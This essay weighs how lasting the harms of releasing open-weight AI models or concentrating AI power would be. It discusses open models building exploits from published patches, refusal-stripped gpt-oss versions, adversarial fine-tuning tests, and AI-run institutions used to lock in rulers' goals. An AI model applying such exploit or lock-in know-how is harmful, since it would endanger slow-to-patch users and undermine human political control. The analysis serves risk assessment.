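Copies of LLaMA, which leaked in 2023, are still in circulation, but hardly anyone now counts them among the dangers of AI, because better models have overtaken them. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. The largest version of Meta's next model, Llama 2, scores 113, while the best closed model of spring 2026 scores 159. Supporters of open release can therefore argue that although publishing weights is permanent, the weights matter less each year as newer models surpass them and defenders learn to cope with what they can do.

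Llama 2 is a poor test of this argument, though, because it was never very dangerous. Whether a model that was dangerous at release would become safe in the same way depends on the kind of danger.

### Relative and absolute capability

Some harms depend on a model's relative capability, meaning how good it is compared with the defenders' tools. For example, a criminal who uses an AI model to break into a company's network has to get past the company's security, which may include newer AI models. As those defences improve, a criminal using an old model is less likely to succeed, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

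Other harms depend on absolute capability, meaning what a model lets a person do regardless of how it compares with newer models. A model that can guide a novice through making a known virus can still do so after better models come out, and the virus will be just as infectious. Similarly, better image generators don't protect people from a model that turns ordinary photographs into convincing fake nudes. These dangers shrink only if people take measures outside the model, such as screening DNA orders or prosecuting those who publish the images.

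A released model's capability declines on its own only relative to newer models, and defenders still have to install the newer tools to benefit. The effect also depends on who has the newer models. When a stronger open-weight model appears, attackers can switch to it, and the older release no longer adds much danger. Although nobody is safer as a result, the older release looks like less of a mistake, because people would soon have had something as good anyway.

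The formula for the total harm from a mistake shows how much this distinction matters. Suppose a released model initially does 10 units of expected harm a year. Eight come from attacks that depend on relative capability, and this part halves every year as defences improve. The other two come from attacks that depend on absolute capability, and this part stays constant. A harm that shrinks by a fraction *d* each year has the same discounted total as a constant harm with a yearly chance *d* of ending. At a discount rate of 0.02, the shrinking part therefore adds up to 8/(0.02 + 0.5), or about 15 units, and the constant part to 2/0.02, or 100. The numbers are invented, but they show that a fifth of the initial harm can account for almost nine-tenths of the total.

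### The adaptation buffer

Defences take time to build, so the effect of a release also depends on how much warning people had. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability first appearing in the best models and becoming widely available. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

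Toner's objection starts from the fact that training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of performance rapidly gets cheaper. A rule aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, but a rule aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people and machines every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

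Toner therefore assumes that dangerous capabilities will spread, and concentrates on what people can do before they do. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open versions of new capabilities for months or years, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities are coming. She thinks attacks could still do enormous damage if AI advances very fast or if the defences turn out to be very hard to build.

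In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described how cheaper computing and better algorithms let more people reach a given level of performance, but also let the biggest spenders reach new levels first. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability before most others have it, and can warn them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), considers what to do with such a warning. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected once a capability has spread to a given extent, by preventing harmful uses, defending against them or repairing the damage.

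If a capability becomes widely available *B* months after it first appears, and a defence against it takes *D* months to build, people go without that defence for *D* − *B* months, or for no time if *D* is less than *B*. If the buffer *B* is six months, a defence that takes four months is ready in time, while one that takes five years leaves people exposed for four and a half years. In practice defenders start some time after the capability appears, because somebody first has to notice it and tell them. If a capability first appears in an open-weight model, there is no buffer because it is widely available immediately.

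In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called for urgent action on AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could limit powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users.

### How far open-weight models lag

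In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For each day up to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

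Epoch also says the real gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. But if a company keeps both a model and its capabilities secret, the extra lag gives outside defenders no extra warning.

A general score is a poor measure of any particular danger, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skill separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would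 take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that test as a closed model nearly seven months older.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks, none of which had active defenders. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warns that the result doesn't show how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking skill that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

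Later results don't show the gap closing steadily. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that lag for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber score. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. The testing company Vals found a smaller difference in November. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in Vals's tests, a DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, against about 81% for an OpenAI model with restricted access. The DeepSeek model was further behind in the harder scenario, where it achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model achieved 27. These results are compatible with Epoch's estimate, because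 a gap in success rates doesn't convert directly into months.

The lag in hacking seems to be about half a year. AISI says its figures support no conclusion about other capabilities, so we can't use them to estimate the lag in biology.

### Software: quick to repair, slow to update

Software can change a lot in half a year. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, roughly as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Once Mozilla has fixed a flaw and a user has installed the update, no model, old or new, can exploit that flaw on the user's computer.

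But many users install updates late. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Mozilla normally keeps bug details private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

Updating late is becoming more dangerous. A patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, but turning that clue into a working attack used to require scarce experts. When Anthropic tried Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built eight working attacks by itself. Anthropic could restrict access to that model, but *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.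 The model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published in the browser's code but not yet delivered to users, so even people who install every update immediately would have been vulnerable for a while.

Fixing a flaw quietly before announcing it may not help much either. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, reports that a programmer found that his AI agents could locate a flaw once he knew roughly what it concerned.

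So many critical flaws in widely used software came to light in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He read reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, and expected the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time before levelling off. A wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence, since both the people who can repair a flaw and the people who want to exploit it learn from each disclosure. Organisations that update slowly are the most exposed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open release who points out that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

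Some evidence suggests that good defences can stop an older model even when newer ones get through. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not take over the network in any run, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed. No human defenders were watching, and a fault in the network's router made the attack easier than AISI had intended, so the older model's failure is stronger evidence for the defences. If most real networks were as well protected, a published model of GPT-5.6 Sol's strength would probably do much less harm.

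Zero Energy lacked the old equipment and careless users found in most real networks. AISI also thinks the models could do better with improved tools, a bigger budget or a human guide. The test therefore shows that a defence can hold against a particular model used in a particular way, but it does not show that the model has become harmless.

### Biology: defences that take years

Vaccination is the closest equivalent to a software update for the human body, and it is slow even when it goes extraordinarily well. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and in December regulators first authorised a vaccine based on large trials. By then the disease had killed well over a million people. At the end of 2021, most people in low-income countries had still not received a first dose.

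Toner's suggestions for biology are mostly things to build before an outbreak. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting new diseases earlier, and developing broader vaccines and the capacity to produce them quickly. She says she is no expert and offers the list only as a sketch. Some of these would take much longer than others. Within months, a government can buy masks and a DNA supplier can start checking its customers, but researchers have been pursuing a universal flu vaccine for decades.

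Screening orders for materials is especially useful against a model's absolute capability, because a person who learns from the model what to do still can't easily get what they need to do it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, want more rigorous screening of DNA orders for this reason. Screening has to cover nearly all suppliers, though, since an attacker needs only one that doesn't check.

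If some of these defences take five or ten years to build, six months of warning helps little unless governments started building them long ago. Toner thought in early 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Neither statement establishes that a novice could carry out the whole project, so it's hard to say how much of the buffer has passed.

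### How an old model can get better

Users can improve a released model, sometimes long after its release, but the argument from obsolescence assumes that the model stays the same while everything around it improves.

Better fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, can make a model more capable after its release. When Meta published its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, developers outside the leading companies had no established method for teaching such a model to reason at length before answering. By February 2025, researchers had shown that about a thousand worked examples were enough to teach an open-weight model to do this. People who had downloaded an older model could then try the same method on it.

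Users can also give a model better tools or let it work for longer. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that rated models by the length of hacking task they could handle, measured in the time a human expert would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and about 10.5 hours with ten million. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, but nothing prevents someone from giving an open-weight model a bigger budget, and the price of doing so tends to fall.

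Few individuals can afford the hardware to run Kimi K3 today, but computers will get cheaper and people will find better ways to compress the model. New, smaller models can spread a capability even faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less.

A model's relative capability may still decline despite these improvements, since newer models and defenders can use many of the same techniques. But its absolute capability can only grow, because later discoveries don't take away what people have already learned to do with a file they possess. A developer that tests only the model it is about to publish will therefore tend to underestimate what people will eventually do with it.

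### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, for more safety testing. Özcan and colleagues recount that before publishing it in August, the company trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It also reports that leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. OpenAI accepted that gpt-oss could add some biological risk, but judged it not substantially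 more dangerous than existing models and released it.

This was a much better test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since, as OpenAI had assumed in the test. But OpenAI could only use the training methods and tools it had in 2025, so its worst-case result applies to that year and may not hold in 2030.

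The comparison with existing models also offers limited reassurance because it measures only marginal risk, the amount a release adds to what people can already do. If every release were 5% more dangerous than the one before, each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little, yet after ten releases the danger would be 63% greater. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard keeps shifting and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

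### Measuring how fast the effects fade

Effective irreversibility is low when the harm depends on beating a defence that someone can improve quickly, and most potential victims adopt the improvement. A browser that updates itself comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, apart from the interval that GLM-5.3 exploited, but a hospital scanner running software that nobody has updated for years does not. Effective irreversibility is high when a model gives people an ability that no newer model can take away and outside defences take years to put in place, especially if a single successful use could kill a great many people.

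Most published tests can't show where a given model falls between these extremes, because they usually put successive models through the same test, which measures how fast models are improving. To measure how fast a released model is becoming less dangerous, testers would have to retest that same model as tools and defences change. For example, every six months they could combine the published weights with the best current training methods and tools, then try them against simulated networks that match those companies and hospitals run at the time, including poorly maintained ones. The yearly fall in the success rate would give a rough value for *d* in the formula. If the success rate rose instead, the release would be getting more dangerous.

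Testers would also need to know how many machines remain unpatched one month, three months and a year after a fix comes out, because an average success rate can hide a large group of victims for whom nothing has improved. In biology, they could repeat controlled trials of how much the old model helps novices with harmless stand-in tasks. They could also track what share of DNA suppliers screen their orders and how quickly health agencies detect outbreaks in exercises. If the old model still helps novices as much after several years and those defences have barely improved, *d* for the biological risk is close to zero.

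## How dominant firms lose their position, and what AI changes

The opposite mistake, concentrating control over AI, could begin as ordinary business success. One or a few companies might come to supply nearly all advanced AI, leaving customers and governments with no other supplier. Scott Alexander worried less about this in 2015 than about careless release, partly because Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft. Whether such precedents are reassuring depends on how long earlier monopolies lasted and what ended them.

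### Four American monopolies

The dates of dominance below are approximate, because a firm's grip on a market rarely starts or ends in a particular year.

| Firm and market | Period of dominance | What weakened it | Government's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, oil refining | 1880 to 1911 | Rivals in new oilfields, then break-up | Filed 1906, won 1911 |
| AT&T, telephones | 1913 to 1984 | Long-distance rivals, then break-up | Filed 1974, settled 1982 |
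| IBM, computers | mid-1950s to early 1980s | Smaller computers | Filed 1969, dropped 1982 |
| Microsoft, PC operating systems | since about 1990 | Smartphones, though it still leads on PCs | Filed 1998, break-up order overturned 2001 |

Dividing the number of times dominance ended by the total years of dominance gives a crude recovery rate. The first three firms were dominant for about 130 years combined, and Microsoft adds about 36 years of dominance that hasn't ended. Three endings in roughly 165 years is a little under 2% a year. If we count Microsoft's dominance as over by 2010, the rate rises to about 2.7%. At 2% a year, dominance lasts fifty years on average. But these firms are famous partly because their dominance lasted, so the rate for dominant firms in general is probably higher.

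Standard Oil had acquired at least 80% of American refining capacity by 1880, according to *Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator* (Scherer, 2011). It still had 82% at the turn of the century, but only 64% by about the time the Supreme Court dissolved it. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, thinks new oilfields did more than the Court to reduce its dominance. Standard had used its pipelines to control supply from the old fields around Pennsylvania. The fields that opened in Texas, Oklahoma and California were too large to control this way, and rivals built their own pipelines. Williamson, Andreano and Menezes (1966), in *The American Petroleum Industry*, calculated that American crude output rose more than sevenfold between 1889 and 1914. Standard could therefore grow quickly and still lose market share. Its share fell most in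 newer products. It dropped from 85% of fuel oil in 1899 to 31% in 1906–11, but only to 75% of kerosene, where demand was growing slowly.

Crandall had consulted for Microsoft in its antitrust case, so he had an interest in doubting break-ups, but his market-share figures come from a detailed history of the oil industry. Other evidence also suggests the break-up worked slowly. The Court's order created 38 companies but gave shares in all of them to the same stockholders, and *Titan Agonistes* (2004) reports that John D. Rockefeller's fortune tripled afterwards. Competition grew as the new companies expanded beyond their original territories, according to *The Growth of Competition Among the Standard Oil Companies* (1967). Half a century later, eight of these companies were still among the country's eighteen largest oil companies. Scherer found that refining patents stagnated under Standard's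 dominance and increased after the break-up, but demand for petrol was soaring at the same time, so it's hard to say how much of the increase the break-up caused.

AT&T's dominance lasted longest, with some help from its regulator. The Federal Communications Commission began admitting rivals to long-distance service in 1969, but in the mid-1970s it tried to keep one of them, MCI, out of ordinary long-distance calling, and the courts overruled it. Crandall counts AT&T's break-up as the only clear success among the cases he studied, though he thinks a simple regulatory rule would have achieved as much. The break-up was also laborious to administer. The companies asked the court for 35 to 40 exemptions a year, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. Congress ended the arrangement in 1996.

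The government dropped its case against IBM after thirteen years. By then IBM sold none of the products it had offered when the case began, and it was struggling against Apple in personal computers. The suit may still have helped rivals. Some economists think a dominant firm competes less aggressively while it faces a possible break-up.

IBM still dominates mainframes and Microsoft still dominates PC operating systems, but new technology has made both markets less important. New technology may be less likely to weaken a dominant AI company in this way, because the company could use its AI to build that technology itself.

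### Why courts rarely break up a single firm

Crandall reviewed 423 monopolisation cases that the American government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. In 95 of them, the remedy changed the structure of a firm or industry, usually through a breakup. Only three of the 95 involved a firm that had neither merged with its rivals nor colluded with them. A company built by mergers usually has parts that once operated separately, whereas one that grew on its own may not. The judge in the case against United Shoe Machinery refused to divide the firm because it had only one plant.

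If a court broke up a leading AI laboratory, it could give each successor company the complete model, because copying weights costs almost nothing. It would be much harder to divide the researchers and data centres needed to build the next model.

Courts can also leave a firm intact and make it share its technology. In 1956 AT&T settled an earlier case by agreeing to license its patents, more than 7,800 of them, for free. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) cites research showing that this raised follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%. But AT&T kept its telephone monopoly for another 28 years. *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2004) examines ten cases and finds that orders regulating a firm's conduct either achieved nothing to justify their cost or probably left consumers worse off.

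### What could make a lead in AI last

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a working paper published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, gives the fullest economic account of how AI could become a monopoly. Its first argument is that training a leading model is very expensive but answering one more question with it is cheap, so a developer with many customers can spread the training cost more widely.

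An invented example shows how this could reduce the number of developers. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year beyond the cost of running the models, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support six developers. If the frontier cost triples each year while the amount customers pay above running costs only doubles, the market can support four developers after one year, two after two years and one after three. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year. They consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. If the two grow at the same rate, the market in this example can still support six developers.

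A new developer also needs chips and data centres, and some of its competitors own them. Google designs its own AI chips, and Microsoft was for a time OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Such a company can favour its own models or charge rivals more. It can also absorb a rival without formally buying it, as Microsoft did in March 2024 when it hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence. Scherer recounts that Standard Oil did much the same when it couldn't remove the sulphur from its Ohio oil. It bought the small company of Herman Frasch, a chemist who had solved the problem in Canada.

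Developers can train on data from people's use of their models, so the most popular model may improve fastest. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the market tips towards monopoly if this data improves quality strongly enough relative to how quickly it loses its value. This result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that the real market meets this condition. Korinek and Vipra note that user data is not the main source of improvement, and that a lagging firm can catch up if each extra batch of data helps much less than the one before.

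They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the laboratory with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader could keep pulling further ahead. But if two developers have the same resources and improve along the same path, the one that starts six months behind reaches every level six months later, however fast both are moving. Faster progress does make the gap in capability larger. If capability on some scale doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's model about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's model is 64 times as capable. The lead grows in months only if the leader has some further advantage, such as more chips or better researchers.

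Finally, a dominant firm can influence its regulator. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an earlier version of Korinek and Vipra's paper, covers firms lobbying for favourable rules and capturing their regulators. The treatment of MCI shows that a regulator may protect an incumbent even after deciding to let competitors in. In AI, a safety test that costs a large company little might keep a small one out of the market. That is a reason to subsidise the test or scale it to the danger, but a weak reason to abandon it if the danger is serious.

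### The AI market so far

The rankings of AI models have changed quickly. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large technological lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outranked the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on users' preferences. Elon Musk's xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding, and the top model had only about a 58% chance of beating the fourth-placed one on a given request. OpenAI had also cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months.

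In 2026, even the best open-weight models were still only months behind the best closed ones. A company that leads in models today therefore has a temporary advantage, unless something stops others from catching up.

Chips, cloud computing and business customers are much more concentrated, although the published figures have limitations. Korinek and Vipra cite a February 2024 estimate by the bank Wells Fargo that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. The estimate is old and excludes Google's AI chips, which are of a different type. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from a speech in favour of open markets, states that three companies hold about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capability, but gives no source.

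Another widely quoted figure is that three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI models through APIs, the connections that let a company's software call a model. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) takes the figure from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The article's author works for Reflection, which backs open weights and stands to gain if customers worry about depending on closed models. The estimate may still be right, but one from somebody with no stake in the market would be better. The combined share also doesn't show whether customers are moving between the three providers.

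Brookings cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models accounted for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue. This implies that customers paid about six times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones (96/80 divided by 4/20). Brookings attributes this to lock-in, since a company that has built its software around one model may find it expensive to switch. Better quality or service could also explain some of the difference.

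AI models can compete closely even when a few companies control the hardware they run on. A dozen laboratories could compete fiercely while renting data centres filled with Nvidia's chips from the same three companies. If those suppliers favoured one laboratory, the recent turnover among models would be a poor guide to what happened next.

### When a lead becomes more than a market position

A lead is temporary as long as rivals can get the chips, people and money to catch up, and customers can then switch to them. A regulator could check this every few months by measuring how far behind rivals are and how long a large customer takes to change supplier. A leader that stays six months ahead may earn most of the industry's profits and still be replaceable. The warning sign would be a lead that keeps growing while the leader controls what its rivals need to catch up.

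If competition fails, courts are the main alternative, but they are slow. The government's cases in the table took between three and thirteen years. A lawsuit over a particular AI model would probably end after customers had stopped using that model, as happened with IBM's products. Courts are more likely to act in time on things that change slowly, such as the ownership of data centres and exclusive contracts for chips. Regulation can also be slow. Korinek and Vipra doubt that the EU's Digital Markets Act can take effect in time, because a company normally has to meet the law's criteria for three years before the strictest duties apply to it.

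A company can hold a monopoly for decades without gaining political control. American states filed at least 20 lawsuits against Standard Oil between 1904 and 1906, and the company could not stop several states from passing laws against its pricing. It obeyed when the Supreme Court ordered its dissolution, though its owners stayed rich.

Korinek and Vipra expect that whoever controlled AI capable of any cognitive task would gain power far beyond the economy. That power would most plausibly come from the government's dependence on the AI. If the army, the tax office and the courts all relied on one company's models, a government that tried to break up the company would risk its own ability to function. Its investigators might need the company's AI to examine the company's records. Alternatively, a governing party might protect the monopoly in return for help with surveillance or propaganda.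 A court could then still rule against the company, but nobody would enforce the ruling. Enforcing an order against the company would require that the state could do without its models for long enough, and that the officials in charge wanted to enforce it.

The American government passed the first half of that test in June 2026, at least for one company, when its export-control letter led Anthropic to switch off its newest models. This is good evidence that the state could still restrain a leading laboratory. It is less comforting if the danger comes from the government, which could use the same power to keep the best models for itself.

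## How entrenched rulers lose power, and what AI changes

A government that ignores its courts and fixes its elections can still fall. Its soldiers may refuse an order, it may run out of money, or its leader may die before arranging a succession. Political scientists have counted how often autocratic governments end, and their counts give a starting value for the recovery rate h when the danger comes from a ruler rather than a company.

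### How long autocracies have lasted

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), Geddes, Wright and Frantz identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime as the rules, many of them unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and makes policy. A regime can therefore outlast its leader, as Iran's clerical regime outlasted Ayatollah Khomeini. It can also give way to another autocracy, as the Shah's monarchy did in 1979.

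The median regime lasted 14 years, which implies about a 5% chance of falling each year if that chance were constant. But more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. The median wait until a country became democratic was 28 years on one widely used index and 23 on another, which implies a chance of only 2.5% to 3% a year. The famous American monopolies lost their dominance at close to the same rate.

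With 10 units of harm a year and a discount rate of 0.02, the yearly part of the loss comes to about 143 if h is 5% and about 222 if h is 2.5%. The higher value of h is appropriate when the harm comes from one particular group being in charge. The lower value is a better guide when the harm is the loss of political freedom, because replacing one autocrat with another doesn't end that harm.

About 13% of military regimes, in which other officers can restrain the leader, fell each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. Personalist dictatorships, in which one person controls policy and appointments, tended to be short-lived, and more than 80% of those that fell did so through a coup, an uprising, an insurgency or an invasion. Among ousted leaders, 69% of personalists faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of those from regimes run by a dominant party. Fewer than one in five forced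 endings led to democracy, while nearly three-quarters of unforced ones did.

Geddes and colleagues warn that they did not control for other differences between these countries, so something other than force may have prevented democracy. Still, a ruler who used AI to rule with very few allies would probably resemble a personalist dictator more than a junta. He would have good reason to refuse a negotiated exit, and if he fell, another autocrat could easily replace him.

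### How often countries reverse a democratic decline

Control over AI might also become entrenched inside a democracy, as in the hypothetical case of the governing party that came to rely on licensed models. The V-Dem Institute, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political systems, has studied how often countries reverse democratic decline. It uses the term "U-turn" for a decline closely followed by a linked recovery.

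*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that 48% of all declines in democracy since 1900 were reversed within five years of ending, and 70% of those in the last 30 years. A later count by Nord (2025), which includes 2023, found 102 reversals in 198 episodes, or 52%.

These figures are less encouraging than they look, because they also count harsh autocracies that became milder. According to Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, 36 of the 68 episodes in which a country returned to roughly its earlier level of democracy between 1900 and 2022 started and ended without democracy. Among countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, they found that about 82% of recoveries before 1994 lasted at least five years, but nearly 90% of those since then have not. The two that did, in Mali and Malawi, were followed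 by a return to undemocratic rule in the sixth year.

Other definitions give different answers. Nord and Lindberg (2025) studied the 99 declines between 1900 and 2023 that began in democracies. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of them, and 46% of the 99 ended in a U-turn after a breakdown. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) applies a stricter test to 25 countries where elected governments had eroded democracy since 1990. Only four had regained its original quality, and three of those had done so too recently to show that the recovery would last five years. The success rate could therefore be about half by the first study's measure or one in 25 by the second's. The second figure is lower partly because some of the 25 may still recover, but it is closer to what people usually mean by undoing the damage.

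Even a cautious judgment about a democracy can soon be out of date. In January 2025, Nord and Lindberg listed the United States, Brazil and Poland among democracies that had survived a decline without breaking down. In March 2026, Nord, Altman and colleagues judged in *Democracy Report 2026* that the United States had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. They also counted 44 countries becoming less democratic and 18 becoming more so.

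Successful reversals tend to come early, on average about five years after the decline starts. Waiting longer may give a ruler time to remake the country's institutions, as happened in Ghana. Jerry Rawlings seized power at the end of 1981 and ruled for over a decade with little opposition. By the time democratisation began in 1992, he had changed the institutions so thoroughly that Nord and colleagues don't treat the transition as a reversal of his coup.

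Removing the ruler may also leave much of his system in place. Bianchi and colleagues describe how loyalists in Poland's Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the government that won power in 2023, and how Zambia's new president, once a political prisoner, became intolerant of dissent. A new government would be especially tempted to keep an AI surveillance system, since it could use the system against different people without building anything.

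### When the ruler dies

Every ruler so far has been mortal, but a ruler's death in office has usually left the regime in place. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* covers the 79 autocrats who died in office between 1946 and 2012, all from natural causes, according to Good Authority. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that 87% of their regimes were still intact a year later, compared with 43% after leaders left office in other ways. The comparison exaggerates how much a natural death stabilises a regime, because the other exits include coups and civil wars whose organisers often meant to destroy the regime.

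Most rulers who have been in office for 20 years leave only by dying. Even personalist regimes, which depend most on one man, survive such a ruler's death about 80% of the time, a researcher told Meduza in *A very grim portrait* (2023). Uzbekistan's regime, for example, survived the death of Islam Karimov in 2016, after his 25 years as president. The constitution required the chairman of the Senate to take over, but the prime minister did so instead.

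The economist Bryan Caplan nevertheless thought succession was the main weakness of totalitarian states, which try to control nearly all of life. In a 2005 post on Econlib, he wrote that after Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. This is compatible with the figures on leaders' deaths, because Mao's death didn't end the Communist Party's rule, though it greatly reduced the harm the regime did each year. In the formula, a succession may lower L without changing h.

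AI might prevent both effects. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced technology could remove ordinary sources of political change, including the deaths of rulers, since medicine or digital copies of minds could let someone rule indefinitely. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes a method that doesn't need an immortal ruler. By artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do the intellectual work people do.

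Their method starts with a detailed digital record of the founders' goals, stored in many places so that a corrupted copy can be detected and restored from the others. AI systems trained to pursue these goals then run the institutions and check one another. If one begins to interpret its task differently, the others can replace it with an earlier version. A political party has no such backup, because its founders die and each generation of officials reads their words in its own way. If most of the world's economic and military power supported such an institution, they argue, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Their argument is about what would be technically possible, and it assumes that people can make AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal.

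The ruler would also have to want to fix the system's goals permanently, which means giving up the right to change them. Autocrats have rarely been willing to do that. People's aims change, and someone who has just gained enormous power has little reason to bind himself to his current ones. If he keeps the right to amend the goals, the system preserves his authority but not any particular policy. He could later relax his rule, as Deng did, or become more brutal. If he passes that right to an heir, the problem of succession returns.

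### Soldiers, officials and crowds

Rulers have also needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. In Tunisia in 2011, soldiers and civilian officials who had supported Zine Ben Ali helped move the country towards democracy after protests drove him out.

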